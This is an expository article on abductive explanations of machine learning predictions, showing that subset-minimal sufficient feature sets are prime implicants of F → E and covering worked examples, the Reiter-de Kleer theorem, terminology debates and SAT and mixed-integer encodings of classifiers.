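# Abductive explanations as prime implicants, and their use in explaining machine learning predictions

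## What is being explained, and the logic needed to explain it

An abductive explanation of a machine learning prediction is a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a bank's classifier refuses a loan application with twenty entries. The applicant's income and number of missed payments together form an abductive explanation of the refusal if the classifier would refuse every application with those two values, whatever the other eighteen entries were, and neither value alone would guarantee a refusal.

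An abductive explanation identifies which of an input's values were enough for the model's prediction. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) phrase the question as "what is enough to justify this prediction?" They contrast this with asking what would have to change to flip the prediction, which contrastive explanations answer. Both questions concern the model as it stands. In a loan decision, for example, an abductive explanation does not establish whether the applicant would really have defaulted, or why training produced a model that puts so much weight on missed payments.

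The idea combines two older ideas from logic. Prime implicants come from the study of Boolean formulas, where W. V. Quine and Edward McCluskey used them in the 1950s to shorten formulas. Abduction, or reasoning from an observation to something that would account for it, comes from Charles Sanders Peirce's writings on the logic of science.

### A small classifier

A classifier is a function with a fixed list of features, and it maps every combination of feature values to one of a finite number of classes. The instance is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and it has a value for every feature.

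This definition does not depend on how the classifier computes its output. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that takes the results of three medical tests, computes the probability that the patient is pregnant, and answers yes if that probability is at least 0.90. Although the calculation is probabilistic, the classifier's behavior can be written as a table with eight rows, one for each combination of test results, with a yes or no in each.

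A slightly larger classifier is still small enough to check by hand. It has five yes/no features, a, b, c, d and e, and two hidden units between the features and the output y:

- h1 = (a and b)
- h2 = (c and d and e)
- y = (h1 or h2)

In the instance, all five features are true, so both hidden units are true, y is true and the prediction is positive. Of the 32 possible inputs, 11 get a positive prediction: eight have a and b true and four have c, d and e true, with one input in both groups.

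Some of the instance's values are enough to guarantee a positive prediction if, with those values fixed, the prediction stays positive for every combination of values the other features can take.

| Values held at true | Inputs that remain possible | Positive predictions among them | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 8 | 8 | yes |
| a | 16 | 9 | no |
| c, d, e | 4 | 4 | yes |
| c, d | 8 | 5 | no |
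| a, c, d | 4 | 3 | no |

If a and b are true, h1 is true, so y is true whatever the values of c, d and e. Both values are needed, because an input with only a true gets a negative prediction, and so does an input with only b true. If c, d and e are true, h2 is true, so y is again true. All three values are needed here. If e is dropped, the input with only c and d true is allowed, and it gets a negative prediction. The same reasoning applies to c and d. Dropping several values at once also breaks the guarantee, because it allows all the inputs that dropping just one of them would allow.

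Any set that guarantees this prediction must contain {a, b} or {c, d, e}. If a set lacks at least one of a and b, and at least one of c, d and e, it fails because both hidden units are false when the missing features are false. So {a, b} and {c, d, e} are the only abductive explanations of this prediction. The last row of the table shows a set of three values that fails in this way, although the two values in {a, b} are enough, so the number of values is a poor guide to whether a set guarantees the prediction.

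### Literals, terms and prime implicants

We can state the same facts compactly in logic. A literal is a statement about one variable. For a yes/no variable a, the literals are a (the variable is true) and ¬a (the variable is false). A term is a conjunction of literals, which we also treat as a set, so {a, b} means "a and b". The instance is a term with one literal for every feature.

A formula φ entails a formula ψ, written φ ⊨ ψ, if every assignment of truth values that makes φ true also makes ψ true. An implicant of a formula is a term that entails it, so whenever the term is true, the formula is true whatever values the remaining variables take. A prime implicant is an implicant that is no longer an implicant if any of its literals is removed.

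For example, a classifier might make a positive prediction exactly when the formula "(a and b) or (c and d and e)" is true. The term {a, b, ¬c} is an implicant of this formula, but not a prime one, because it is still an implicant without ¬c. The formula has two prime implicants, {a, b} and {c, d, e}.

In this example every prime implicant agrees with the instance, but only because all the instance's features are true. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses a university admissions classifier that accepts anyone who passed the entrance exam and meets at least one further condition: having applied before, having a high grade average, or having work experience. The formula for acceptance has three prime implicants, each of which pairs the exam with one of the further conditions. An applicant named Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but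 his grades are low. Two of the prime implicants therefore explain his admission. The third, exam plus grades, does not, because it is false of him.

Negative predictions are explained in the same way, using the prime implicants of the negated formula. To guarantee a negative prediction in the five-feature classifier, at least one of a and b must be false, which switches off h1, and at least one of c, d and e must be false, which switches off h2. An input with all five features false therefore has six explanations, each with two literals.

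Darwiche and Hirth prove that every decision of a Boolean classifier has at least one explanation of this kind. There is an easy way to see why. The complete instance always guarantees its own prediction, so one can start from there and strip out literals until no more can go. (If the classifier gives every input the same answer, all of them go, and the explanation is the empty set.)

The argument depends on every input having the same fixed list of features, which prevents one complete input from sitting inside another that has a different label. This can happen with texts or graphs of varying size. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) give an example in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*: "great" is a positive review and "not great" is a negative one. Any stretch of text that an explainer selects from the first review also occurs in the second. They found such clashes in nine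 of the ten datasets they checked, which covered molecules, proteins, peptides and sentiment-labelled text.

### Two kinds of minimality

"Minimal" has two meanings here. An explanation is subset-minimal if no literal can be dropped without losing the guarantee. It is smallest, or cardinality-minimal, if no explanation of the same prediction has fewer literals. In the five-feature example, both {a, b} and {c, d, e} are subset-minimal, but only {a, b} is smallest.

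A smallest explanation is always subset-minimal, because otherwise dropping a literal would give a smaller one. But a subset-minimal explanation is not always smallest, as {c, d, e} shows. Bassan and colleagues give an example with a shorter formula, "x1 or (x2 and x3)", and an input with all three features true. The value of x1 is one subset-minimal explanation and the values of x2 and x3 together are another, but only the first is smallest.

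In a trained model the gap can be wider. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a classifier trained to tell Republican from Democratic members of the US House of Representatives by their positions on 16 votes, which it did with 91.0% accuracy. For one member it correctly labelled a Republican, there were 30 subset-minimal explanations. The two shortest had nine votes each, so a smallest explanation need not be unique. Across all the decisions the classifier can make, the explanations had between nine and thirteen votes, and only 35 of the 506 had nine.

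An instance can also have a great many explanations of the same length. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote over 21 yes/no features, all of which are true in the instance. Any 11 features guarantee the result and no 10 do, so there are 352,716 explanations, all of the minimum size.

Smallest and subset-minimal explanations are easily confused. Shih and colleagues introduce their notion as the "smallest subset of features" that makes the rest irrelevant, but their formal definition requires only that no proper subset would do, and they note that explanations of one decision may differ in length. The distinction matters in practice because a smallest explanation is generally much harder to compute, and many tools compute only a subset-minimal one. Recent work typically defines the two separately, as *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) does.

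### Abduction

In everyday use, and in most philosophy, abduction means inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of two friends, Tim and Harry, who fell out badly. Someone then sees them jogging together and infers that they have made up, because that is the best explanation. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence and may be wrong, since they might only have had some business to settle.

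Peirce, who coined the word "abduction", used it in a slightly different sense, for part of the process of generating hypotheses, before anyone tests them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Peirce on Abduction*). In his schema, we observe a surprising fact, notice that it would be a matter of course if some hypothesis were true, and conclude that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true.

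Logicians and computer scientists have turned this into an exact search problem. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, set it out with a background theory F, a stock of available hypotheses and an observation E. A set S of those hypotheses explains E if it meets two conditions:

- S is consistent with F, meaning that some assignment makes both true.
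- S together with F entails E, or in symbols F ∧ S ⊨ E, where ∧ stands for "and".

For a classifier, F is the model formula, the constraints that describe how the model computes its output from its input. The observation E is the prediction, and the hypotheses are the literals of the instance. In the five-feature example, F consists of the three equations for h1, h2 and y, each read as a statement that its two sides have the same truth value, and E is the statement that y is true. h1, h2 and y are auxiliary variables, which occur in F but are not input features, so they cannot be part of an explanation.

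If S = {a, b}, the equation for h1 makes h1 true, and the equation for y then makes y true, so F ∧ S entails E. If S = {a}, the entailment fails, because F allows a case in which a is true and all the other variables, including y, are false. The consistency condition excludes answers such as {a, ¬a}, which entails y only because a contradiction entails everything. The condition always holds here, because all the hypotheses come from one actual input and the model computes an output for that input.

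This kind of abduction is unusual because every candidate hypothesis is already a known fact about the input, whereas a doctor who reasons from symptoms to a disease does not know whether the patient has it. The task is to find a selection of those facts that is enough to entail the prediction. The definition gives no reason to prefer {a, b} to {c, d, e} as an explanation, except that it has fewer literals. According to the supplement on Peirce, virtually no philosopher of science now considers entailment sufficient for explanation. An abductive explanation is therefore precisely defined, but it provides less than a philosopher or a refused applicant might expect from an explanation.

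### The names in use

The concept has several names because two groups arrived at it at about the same time. Shih and colleagues, who started from Boolean functions, called it a prime-implicant explanation, or PI-explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues used abduction, which they believed nobody had yet applied to explaining machine learning models. The term "abductive explanation", often shortened to AXp, belongs to that line of work. Darwiche and Hirth then renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons", a name that Lindner and Möllney had used in 2019 in work on moral judgments. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) treats the two approaches as equivalent and prefers the language of abduction because it extends more readily to models with non-Boolean features or numerical outputs.

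The names are not quite interchangeable, because some uses require a minimal set of features and others don't. Darwiche and Hirth define a sufficient reason as minimal. Bassan and colleagues use the term for any set of features that guarantees the prediction, so {a, b, c} would count, and they add "subset-minimal" or "cardinally minimal" when they require minimality. Marques-Silva calls a set that guarantees the prediction but may include unnecessary features a *weak* abductive explanation. The term "abductive explanation" on its own always means a subset-minimal one.

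### Why ask for a guarantee

Widely used explainers such as LIME and Anchors do not guarantee that an explanation holds for all inputs. LIME samples inputs close to the instance and fits a simpler model to the classifier's predictions on them. Anchors looks for a set of feature values that makes the same prediction highly likely, given some distribution over the other features. In the five-feature example, suppose the features are independent and each is true half the time. Holding a, c and d at true then gives a positive prediction with probability 0.75. A method with a threshold of 0.7 could accept that set, even though the prediction is negative when b and e are both false. A guarantee that no such exceptions exist is useful when a decision may have to withstand an audit or a legal challenge.

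Bassan and colleagues report a common criticism that explanations guaranteed to hold over the entire input space can grow too large to be informative, and that researchers have turned to probabilistic versions for this reason. The voting classifier partly supports this criticism, since even its shortest explanations need nine of the sixteen votes.

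## Why a subset-minimal explanation is a prime implicant

In the five-feature example, the abductive explanations {a, b} and {c, d, e} are also the two prime implicants of the formula "(a and b) or (c and d and e)". That formula was easy to write because the classifier is tiny. For a trained network, we usually have only the prediction E and the model formula F, which contains auxiliary variables such as hidden units.

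In general, the abductive explanations of a prediction are the prime implicants of F → E whose literals all belong to the instance. The formula F → E, read "F implies E", is false when F is true and E is false, and true in every other case.

Ignatiev and colleagues treat the connection as well known and give the argument in a few lines. It is easy to get the formula or the set of literals wrong, so it helps to take the steps one at a time.

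### The proof

Let t be the instance, written as a term, and let C be any subset of its literals. By the definition of abduction, C explains E if C is consistent with F and C together with F entails E.

The consistency condition holds whichever subset C we choose, because the instance and the values the model computes for it make F and every literal in C true.

The remaining condition is the entailment C ∧ F ⊨ E, which means that no assignment makes C and F true and E false. Similarly, C ⊨ (F → E) means that no assignment makes C true and F → E false. Since F → E is false exactly when F is true and E is false, both entailments rule out the same assignments. So C ∧ F entails E if and only if C entails F → E, which is what it means for C to be an implicant of F → E.

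The assignment that makes only a true satisfies F but makes y false, so {a} and F do not entail y. The same assignment makes F → y false, so {a} is not an implicant of F → y.

The definitions of a subset-minimal explanation and a prime implicant both require that no proper subset of C also qualifies. Any subset of C consists of literals from the instance, so by the previous steps it explains E exactly when it is an implicant of F → E. The subset-minimal explanations are therefore the prime implicants of F → E contained in t.

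A smallest explanation is a shortest prime implicant among those contained in t.

Nothing in the proof depends on the features being yes/no variables. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a model that takes two integers, i1 and i2, and outputs 2 if both are zero or negative and 1 otherwise. Their formula F has three auxiliary variables:

- z1 is 1 exactly when i1 ≤ 0.
- z2 is 1 exactly when i2 ≤ 0.
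- z3 is 1 exactly when z1 + z2 ≤ 1. The output is 1 if z3 is 1, and 2 if z3 is 0.

For the instance i1 = 3, i2 = 2, the output is 1. Fixing i1 = 3 makes z1 equal to 0, so z1 + z2 is at most 1. Then z3 and the output are both 1, whatever the value of i2. So {i1 = 3} is an explanation, and by the same reasoning so is {i2 = 2}. The formula F → E has infinitely many prime implicants, since i1 = 1, i1 = 2, i1 = 4 and every other positive value would also guarantee the output, but only {i1 = 3} and {i2 = 2} match this instance's values.

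### Why the formula is F → E and not F

Calling an explanation a prime implicant of the model, as people sometimes loosely do, is wrong if "the model" means F. An implicant of F is a term that makes every equation in F true, however we set the remaining variables. In the five-feature example, {a, b} is not an implicant of F, because with a and b true we can still set h1 to false, and then the equation for h1 fails.

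No set of feature values is an implicant of F. Any such set leaves h1 free, and whatever the features are, one of the two values of h1 violates the equation that defines h1. An implicant of F has to fix h1, h2 and y as well as some of the features. One example is {a, b, ¬c, h1, ¬h2, y}, which records part of a computation but does not explain the prediction.

The implication F → E solves this problem because it is true under every assignment that violates F. Only an assignment that satisfies F can be a counterexample, so a term can be an implicant of F → E without ruling out hidden-unit values that the model would never compute.

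Confusing F with F → E would also make the task look too easy. Programs usually store F as a conjunction of clauses, where a clause is a disjunction of literals. Ignatiev and colleagues note that an algorithm can find a prime implicant of such a formula in polynomial time, given an assignment that satisfies it. For an arbitrary formula, the known methods call a solver for a hard search problem, and the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of literals. F → E is equivalent to "not F, or E", which is generally not a conjunction of clauses even when F is, so the polynomial-time method does not apply.

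### Why the literals must come from the instance

In the running example, F → y is false only when F is true and y is false. In that case, the equation for y makes h1 and h2 false. The other two equations then require that a and b are not both true, and that c, d and e are not all true. So F → y is true exactly when at least one of the following holds: y, h1, h2, "a and b", or "c and d and e". These five terms contain no negations, and none of them contains another, so they are exactly the prime implicants of F → y.

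| Prime implicant of F → y | Why it guarantees y | Explanation of the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| {y} | It is the prediction itself | No: y is the output |
| {h1} | The equation for y | No: h1 is a hidden unit |
| {h2} | The equation for y | No: h2 is a hidden unit |
| {a, b} | The equations for h1 and y | Yes |
| {c, d, e} | The equations for h2 and y | Yes |

The three shortest prime implicants are useless as explanations. Saying that the output is positive because the output is positive is true but uninformative. The fact that h1 is true describes the inside of the network, but the applicant or doctor who asked for an explanation wanted one in terms of the input.

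Even a prime implicant built only from features may be false of the instance, as exam plus grades was for Greg, and it can be shorter than any explanation. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) describes a loan classifier that accepts an applicant who is employed and is either male or a property owner. Alice is employed, is not male and rents her apartment, so the classifier rejects her. Rejection has two prime implicants, {¬employed} and {¬male, ¬owner}. The first is shorter but false of Alice, so her only explanation is the second, which shows that her sex played a part in the decision.

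A smallest explanation is therefore not always a shortest prime implicant of the whole formula. A program that found the shortest prime implicant first and then checked it against Alice would have to reject it and keep searching.

Restricting the literals to the instance also removes candidates that contradict F. For a negative prediction in the five-feature example, the formula is F → ¬y, and one of its prime implicants is {h1, ¬a}. No assignment that satisfies F makes h1 true and a false. The term is an implicant of F → ¬y only because it contradicts F, and it is an implicant of F → y for the same reason. Abduction's consistency condition is meant to exclude such terms.

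### Removing the auxiliary variables

Shih, Choi and Darwiche, among others, start from Boolean functions, so their formulas have no hidden units. In their work, an explanation is a prime implicant of the classifier's input-output function, or of its negation when the prediction is negative. We can see why this gives the same explanations by removing the auxiliary variables from F → E with universal quantification.

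To quantify a formula universally over a yes/no variable h is to require that the formula is true for both values of h. The result is the formula with h set to true, joined by "and" to the formula with h set to false. We can apply this to F → y in the form found above:

y or h1 or h2 or (a and b) or (c and d and e)

Setting y to true makes the whole formula true, and setting y to false deletes y from the list. Both versions must hold, so the list without y remains. The same calculation deletes h1 and then h2, which leaves the classifier's input-output function, "(a and b) or (c and d and e)".

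The same reasoning applies to any model. For a fixed input, any setting of the auxiliary variables that differs from what the model computes makes F false and F → E true, so it imposes no requirement. The setting that the model does compute makes F true, so F → E is true only if E is. The quantified formula is therefore true for an input exactly when the model predicts E for that input.

A term made of feature literals does not mention the auxiliary variables, so if it entails F → E, it does so for every setting of them. This is the same as entailing the quantified formula. The prime implicants of F → E that contain only feature literals are therefore the prime implicants of the input-output function, and the explanations are those that agree with the instance.

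The quantifier over the auxiliary variables has to be universal. If we required only that *some* setting of them make F → y true, every input would meet the requirement, because we could set y to true. The empty set would then explain every positive prediction.

Liu and Lorini build this quantification into their logic. For a set of features X, their formula [X]φ means that φ holds for every input that agrees with the actual one on the features in X. If φ states the prediction and [X]φ is true, then X guarantees the prediction. They connect this to invariance under intervention, a philosophical notion developed by James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock. Alice is still rejected however we change her employment and address, as long as her sex and ownership status stay the same. Liu and Lorini point out that their classifiers have no variables between input and output, so questions about chains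 of causes do not arise. Two networks with different hidden units but the same input-output function therefore have the same abductive explanations.

For this to work, F has to describe the model correctly. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, set out the requirement for a Boolean model:

- For every input, at least one setting of the auxiliary variables satisfies F and gives the output that the model computes.
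- No setting of the auxiliary variables satisfies F and gives a different output.

F may allow several settings for the same input, provided they all give the right output. This second requirement is easy to break by accident. Suppose F contained only half of the equation for h1, namely "if h1 is true, then a and b are true". F would then allow a and b to be true while h1 and y are false. The set {a, b} would no longer entail y, so a correct explanation would be lost even though the classifier had not changed. If the first requirement fails for some input, F → E is true for that input whatever the model predicts, so the input does not affect the explanations. Excluding an input this way is useful if it cannot occur, but is otherwise a mistake.

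Researchers studying circuits have long left out internal variables. In *Efficient Consequence Finding*, Simon and del Val define an abductive explanation relative to a chosen set of variables, called assumptions. For adders, multipliers and other circuits, they choose the input variables as assumptions and explain an observed output using only these, "forgetting all internal variables". A neural network written as a formula has the same structure, with hidden units in place of internal wires.

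### The theorem of Reiter and de Kleer

The link between abduction and prime implicants is decades older than its use in machine learning. In *Foundations of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* (1987), Reiter and de Kleer describe a problem solver made up of a reasoner for a particular subject and a general-purpose store, which they call a clause management system. The reasoner sends clauses to the store. It can then send a query and receive the simplest hypotheses that would establish the query.

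Call the stored clauses K and the query Q, which is also a clause. Reiter and de Kleer define a support for Q as a clause S such that K entails "S or Q" but does not entail S alone. The hypothesis is the negation of S, which is a conjunction of literals. Abduction requires that K and the hypothesis together entail Q, which holds exactly when K entails "S or Q". It also requires that the hypothesis be consistent with K, which holds exactly when K does not entail S. A support is minimal if no proper subset of its literals forms a support.

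In their example, the reasoner wants to explain g and has found three ways to derive it: from "p and q and r", from "not p, and q", and from "not q, and r". The first and third are not minimal, because r is enough by itself. Suppose r is true. If q is false, the third rule gives g. If q is true, either the first or the second rule gives g, depending on p. The store returns r, "not p, and q", and the trivial answer g.

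The store finds these answers through what Reiter and de Kleer call the prime implicants of K. They use the term for a clause (a disjunction) that K entails and that has no proper subset that K also entails. Such a clause is now called a prime implicate. It is the dual of a prime implicant in today's sense, which is a minimal conjunction that entails a formula. Reiter and de Kleer knew that their definition was the dual of the one used in circuit design, and kept the name because the two concepts have the same formal properties once "and" and "or" are swapped.

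Their Theorem 2 states that every minimal support S for Q comes from a prime implicate P of K. P shares at least one literal with Q, and S is what remains of P after we remove the literals of Q. The proof runs as follows:

- K entails "S or Q", so some prime implicate P of K lies within the literals of S and Q. We can find it by deleting literals until no more can go.
- P shares a literal with Q. Otherwise P would lie entirely within S, and K would entail S, which the definition of a support forbids.
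- P contains every literal of S. Otherwise the part of S that lies in P would be a smaller support.
- S has no literal in common with Q, because such a literal would be redundant in "S or Q" and a minimal support has no redundant literals. So taking Q's literals away from P leaves exactly S.

The converse is false, and Reiter and de Kleer give a counterexample. Let K contain the clauses {p1, c1} and {p1, p2, c2}, and let the query be {c1, c2}. Both clauses are prime implicates of K, and both share a literal with the query. Removing the query's literals from the first clause leaves {p1}, which is a minimal support. Removing them from the second leaves {p1, p2}, which is a support but is not minimal, because it contains {p1}. In terms of hypotheses, if p1 is false then c1 is true, which establishes "c1 or c2" without any assumption about p2.

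The problem arises because the two prime implicates share different literals with the query. This cannot happen when the query is a single literal. In that case, by Corollary 4, the minimal supports are exactly what remains of the prime implicates containing that literal after we delete it. For longer queries, by Theorem 5, we can find the minimal supports by collecting all the candidates and discarding any that properly contains another.

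Corollary 4 gives a second way to find the explanations in the five-feature example. We treat F as the stored clauses and y as the query, then list the prime implicates of F that contain y.

| Prime implicate of F | After deleting y | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| {¬a, ¬b, y} | {¬a, ¬b} | a and b |
| {¬c, ¬d, ¬e, y} | {¬c, ¬d, ¬e} | c and d and e |
| {¬h1, y} | {¬h1} | h1 |
| {¬h2, y} | {¬h2} | h2 |
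| {¬y, y} | {¬y} | y |

The hypotheses are the same five terms as before. So F is relevant by itself, but through its prime implicates rather than its prime implicants.

The last row is odd because "y or not y" follows from any formula. It still counts as a prime implicate by Reiter and de Kleer's definition, since F entails neither "y" nor "not y" alone. In *Clause Management Systems (CMS)*, Tsiknis and Kean (1988) reserve "prime implicate" for clauses that are not tautologies, as most authors now do, and call the larger collection "minimal implicates". A hypothesis that comes from a tautology is a trivial support, with which the query explains itself. They expected most applications to need only nontrivial supports. Discarding trivial supports removes {y} from the list of five but leaves {h1} and {h2}. To remove those, we have to specify which variables a hypothesis may use. Johan de Kleer's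 earlier system already did this by marking some variables as assumptions.

A prediction is often more complicated than one literal. For example, a network that sorts images into ten classes predicts "cat" when its score for "cat" is higher than the other nine scores. The standard method for such cases, given by Brachman and Levesque (2005), is to add to the stored knowledge F a statement that a new variable p is true exactly when the complicated formula is, and then explain p. Any prediction then becomes a one-literal query, so Corollary 4 applies.

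The 1987 theorem describes every minimal hypothesis for a query, which is more than we need to explain a single prediction. Reiter and de Kleer warn that the number of prime implicates can grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to Simon and del Val, researchers soon found that systems based on prime implicates often ran out of resources even on moderately sized problems, and interest faded. Explaining one prediction is easier in an important respect, because the instance is already a term that guarantees the prediction, and we need only one prime implicant inside it.

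### The extension to first-order logic

Reiter and de Kleer worked with propositional logic, in which every variable is true or false. Many classifiers have numeric features, such as age or blood pressure. We need the richer language of first-order logic for these, because its variables can stand for numbers or other objects and a literal can state that a variable has a certain value.

Ignatiev and colleagues credit the link between abductive explanations and prime implicants to Pierre Marquis, citing his works from 1991 and 2000. They take their first-order definition of a prime implicant from the 1991 work. In *Prime Implicate Generation in Equational Logic*, Echenim, Peltier and Tourret cite the 2000 work for the propositional case and list the 1991 work among the few that go beyond propositional logic.

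Echenim and colleagues state the connection in its dual form. If a hypothesis H and some axioms together entail an observation, then the axioms and the negated observation entail the negation of H. For a classifier, the negation of an explanation is therefore an implicate of "F and not E". This formula is the negation of F → E, so its prime implicates are the negations of the prime implicants of F → E. In the five-feature example, the prime implicates of "F and not y" are ¬y, ¬h1, ¬h2, "¬a or ¬b" and "¬c or ¬d or ¬e", which are the negations of the five prime implicants of F → y.

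One use of this connection is to find a missing assumption in a computer program. Suppose a program takes a nonempty list l1 and a list l2 of length 1, and replaces everything after the first element of l1 with l2. The programmer expects l1 to have length 2 afterwards. This is wrong if l1 and l2 are the same list, because the list then loops back on itself. The description of the program and the negated expectation together imply l1 = l2, so the hypothesis the programmer forgot to state is the negation, l1 ≠ l2. The reasoning has the same form as an explanation of a prediction, except that here the hypothesis is a new condition rather than a known fact.

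The first-order definition of a prime implicant needs some care. In the preprint of their paper, Ignatiev and colleagues' Definition 2 has one entailment the wrong way round. It requires that C is an implicant of the formula, and then adds the condition:

*If C′ is an implicant and C′ entails C, then C entails C′.*

A term that entails C is at least as specific as C, so this condition selects the most specific implicants when it should select the least specific. For the formula "(a and b) or (c and d and e)", it would reject {a, b}. The term {a, b, c} is also an implicant and entails {a, b}, but {a, b} does not entail {a, b, c}. The full instance {a, b, c, d, e} would pass, because no consistent term over these five features is more specific. The condition should read:

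*If C′ is an implicant and C entails C′, then C′ entails C.*

Now {a, b, c} fails, because it entails the implicant {a, b}, which does not entail {a, b, c}. The term {a, b} passes, because the only other terms it entails are {a}, {b} and the empty term, and none of these is an implicant. If every variable has at least two possible values, one consistent conjunction of literals of the form "variable = value" entails another exactly when it contains all of the other's literals. The corrected condition is therefore equivalent to the familiar one, that no proper subset of C is an implicant. The same paper states the propositional definition correctly, and its algorithms search for terms that are minimal in this sense, so the slip does not affect its results.

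### Whether these explanations are really abductive

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, who work in formal verification, argue in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) that work on abductive explanations misuses the term "abduction", because abduction is not restricted to samples. A sample here is one particular input with its actual values.

Their objection makes sense in the context of program verification. The papers they cite for the proper use of the term are about finding invariants and preconditions, conditions that help prove a program behaves correctly. A hypothesis there can be a general formula, such as an inequality relating two variables, but an abductive explanation of a prediction can only repeat some of the values in one input. This is a severe restriction for continuous features, because fixing even one feature to an exact value leaves a set of inputs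 with zero volume.

Their own small network shows how much such explanations can leave out. It has two hidden units and three features, x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 4. Its equations can be simplified to show that it predicts the first class exactly when 4·x2 ≤ 6·x1 + 5·x3, which holds in about 91% of the cube of possible inputs. The input (1, 1, 3) belongs to this class, but none of its values guarantees the prediction alone. For example, fixing only x3 = 3 still allows the input (0, 4, 3), which belongs to the other class because 16 is greater than 15. Any two of the three values are enough, so there are three abductive explanations, each covering only a line through the cube. None of them shows that a high x2 counts against the class and that high values of x1 and x3 can offset it.

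Labbaf and colleagues propose "space explanations" instead. A space explanation is any formula over the features that guarantees the class, so the inequality above would qualify. The researchers tested these explanations on a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features. On average, an abductive explanation fixed about eight features to exact values. Space explanations fixed none, and needed only one solver call compared with 13 for the abductive ones. But they were harder to read, averaging 51 equations and inequalities each. Exhaustive simplification reduced this to about six, but raised the average time from 0.04 seconds to about eight seconds.

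Létoffé and colleagues call the objection an "emergent controversy" and reply to it in an appendix. They take a standard definition of abduction from Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob (1995) and show that abductive explanations fit it. In that definition, a solution is a set of hypotheses that meets the same two conditions as before, consistency and entailment. The observed facts it must entail are called manifestations.

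Their construction adds a variable to the model formula for each feature, which is true exactly when the feature has its value from the instance. It also adds a variable o, which is true exactly when the model's output is the one to be explained. In the five-feature example, a is true in the instance, so s_a is true exactly when a is true. If a were false in the instance, s_a would be true exactly when a is false. The theory is F together with these definitions, the hypotheses are the five new feature variables, and the manifestation is o.

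The set {s_a, s_b} is then a solution. It is consistent with the theory because every other feature can take its value from the instance, and it entails o because a and b guarantee the prediction. In general, a set of the new variables is a solution exactly when the corresponding feature values guarantee the prediction, and the subset-minimal solutions are the abductive explanations. The hidden units cause no difficulty because they belong to the theory, not to the hypotheses.

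The reply seems right about the name. Labbaf and colleagues are correct that abduction in general is not restricted to samples, but its definition leaves the choice of hypotheses open, so the restricted case still counts as abduction. Ignatiev and colleagues had described a less restricted version for yes/no features, in which the hypotheses include both literals of every feature and the explanations need not agree with any particular input. They used a specific input for the general case partly because numerical features would give infinitely many hypotheses. The critics also still use the word. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a 2026 tutorial by Kolárik, Sharygina and colleagues, describes VeriX, a tool that computes explanations of this kind for neural networks, as "abduction-based".

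The more substantial part of the objection is that an explanation built from the instance's literals cannot express a relationship between features, whatever we call the explanation. The proof shows that such an explanation is a least specific guarantee among conjunctions of those literals. A richer language may allow a more general guarantee, such as the inequality for the small network with three features.

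## Writing the model as a formula

To test whether a set of feature values C guarantees a prediction E, a program uses a solver to check whether C, the model formula F and the negation of E can all be true together. If they cannot, C and F entail E. The solver works only from the formulas it receives, so a mistake in F or E produces a wrong explanation without warning.

For the five-feature example, F takes ten clauses. Three of them replace the equation h1 = (a and b):

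- ¬h1 or a
- ¬h1 or b
- h1 or ¬a or ¬b

The equation for h2 becomes four clauses and the equation for y becomes three. This method is the Tseitin transformation, which uses an extra variable for each part of a formula. To test {a, b}, the program adds a, b and ¬y. The third clause above then forces h1 to be true, and the clause "y or ¬h1" forces y to be true, which contradicts ¬y. The solver finds no solution, so {a, b} guarantees the prediction.

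### What F has to get right

The simplest way to meet Létoffé and colleagues' two requirements is to ensure that every input has exactly one completion in F, meaning one setting of the auxiliary variables that satisfies F, and that this completion contains the model's real output.

If F also allows outputs that the model does not give, an explanation may contain features that the prediction does not need, but it still guarantees the prediction. Missing solutions are a more serious fault. If F has no solution for some input, the solver cannot find that input as a counterexample, so a set of features that does not guarantee the prediction can pass the test.

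### A ReLU network as mixed-integer constraints

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. To explain networks of these units, Ignatiev and colleagues used an encoding from *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017). The encoding consists of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

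Each unit gets three variables: its output y, a slack s, and a sign variable z that is 0 or 1. If r is the weighted sum plus the constant, the constraints are:

- r = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- if z = 1, then y ≤ 0
- if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

The equation splits r into a positive part y and a negative part s, and z ensures that at least one of them is zero. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a block of two inputs and two units:

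- 2x1 − x2 − 1 = y1 − s1
- x1 + x2 + 1 = y2 − s2

For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 2, the constraints have one solution:

| Unit | r | y | s | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If z1 were 0, s1 would have to be 0 and y1 would be −1, which the constraints forbid. If z2 were 1, y2 would have to be 0 and s2 would be −4, which they also forbid. Fischetti and Jo note that the same reasoning works layer by layer through a whole network. The only variable not fixed is z when r is exactly zero, which is harmless because y is zero either way.

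We can turn the block into a small classifier to see what mistakes in the encoding would do. Suppose both inputs range from 0 to 5, and the classifier chooses the second class if y2 > y1, that is, if x1 < 2·x2 + 2, and the first class otherwise. The input (1, 2) is in the second class, and either value alone guarantees that class. If x1 = 1, the inequality holds for every allowed x2. If x2 = 2, it becomes x1 < 6, which holds for every allowed x1. Fixing neither value is not enough, because (5, 0) is in the first class.

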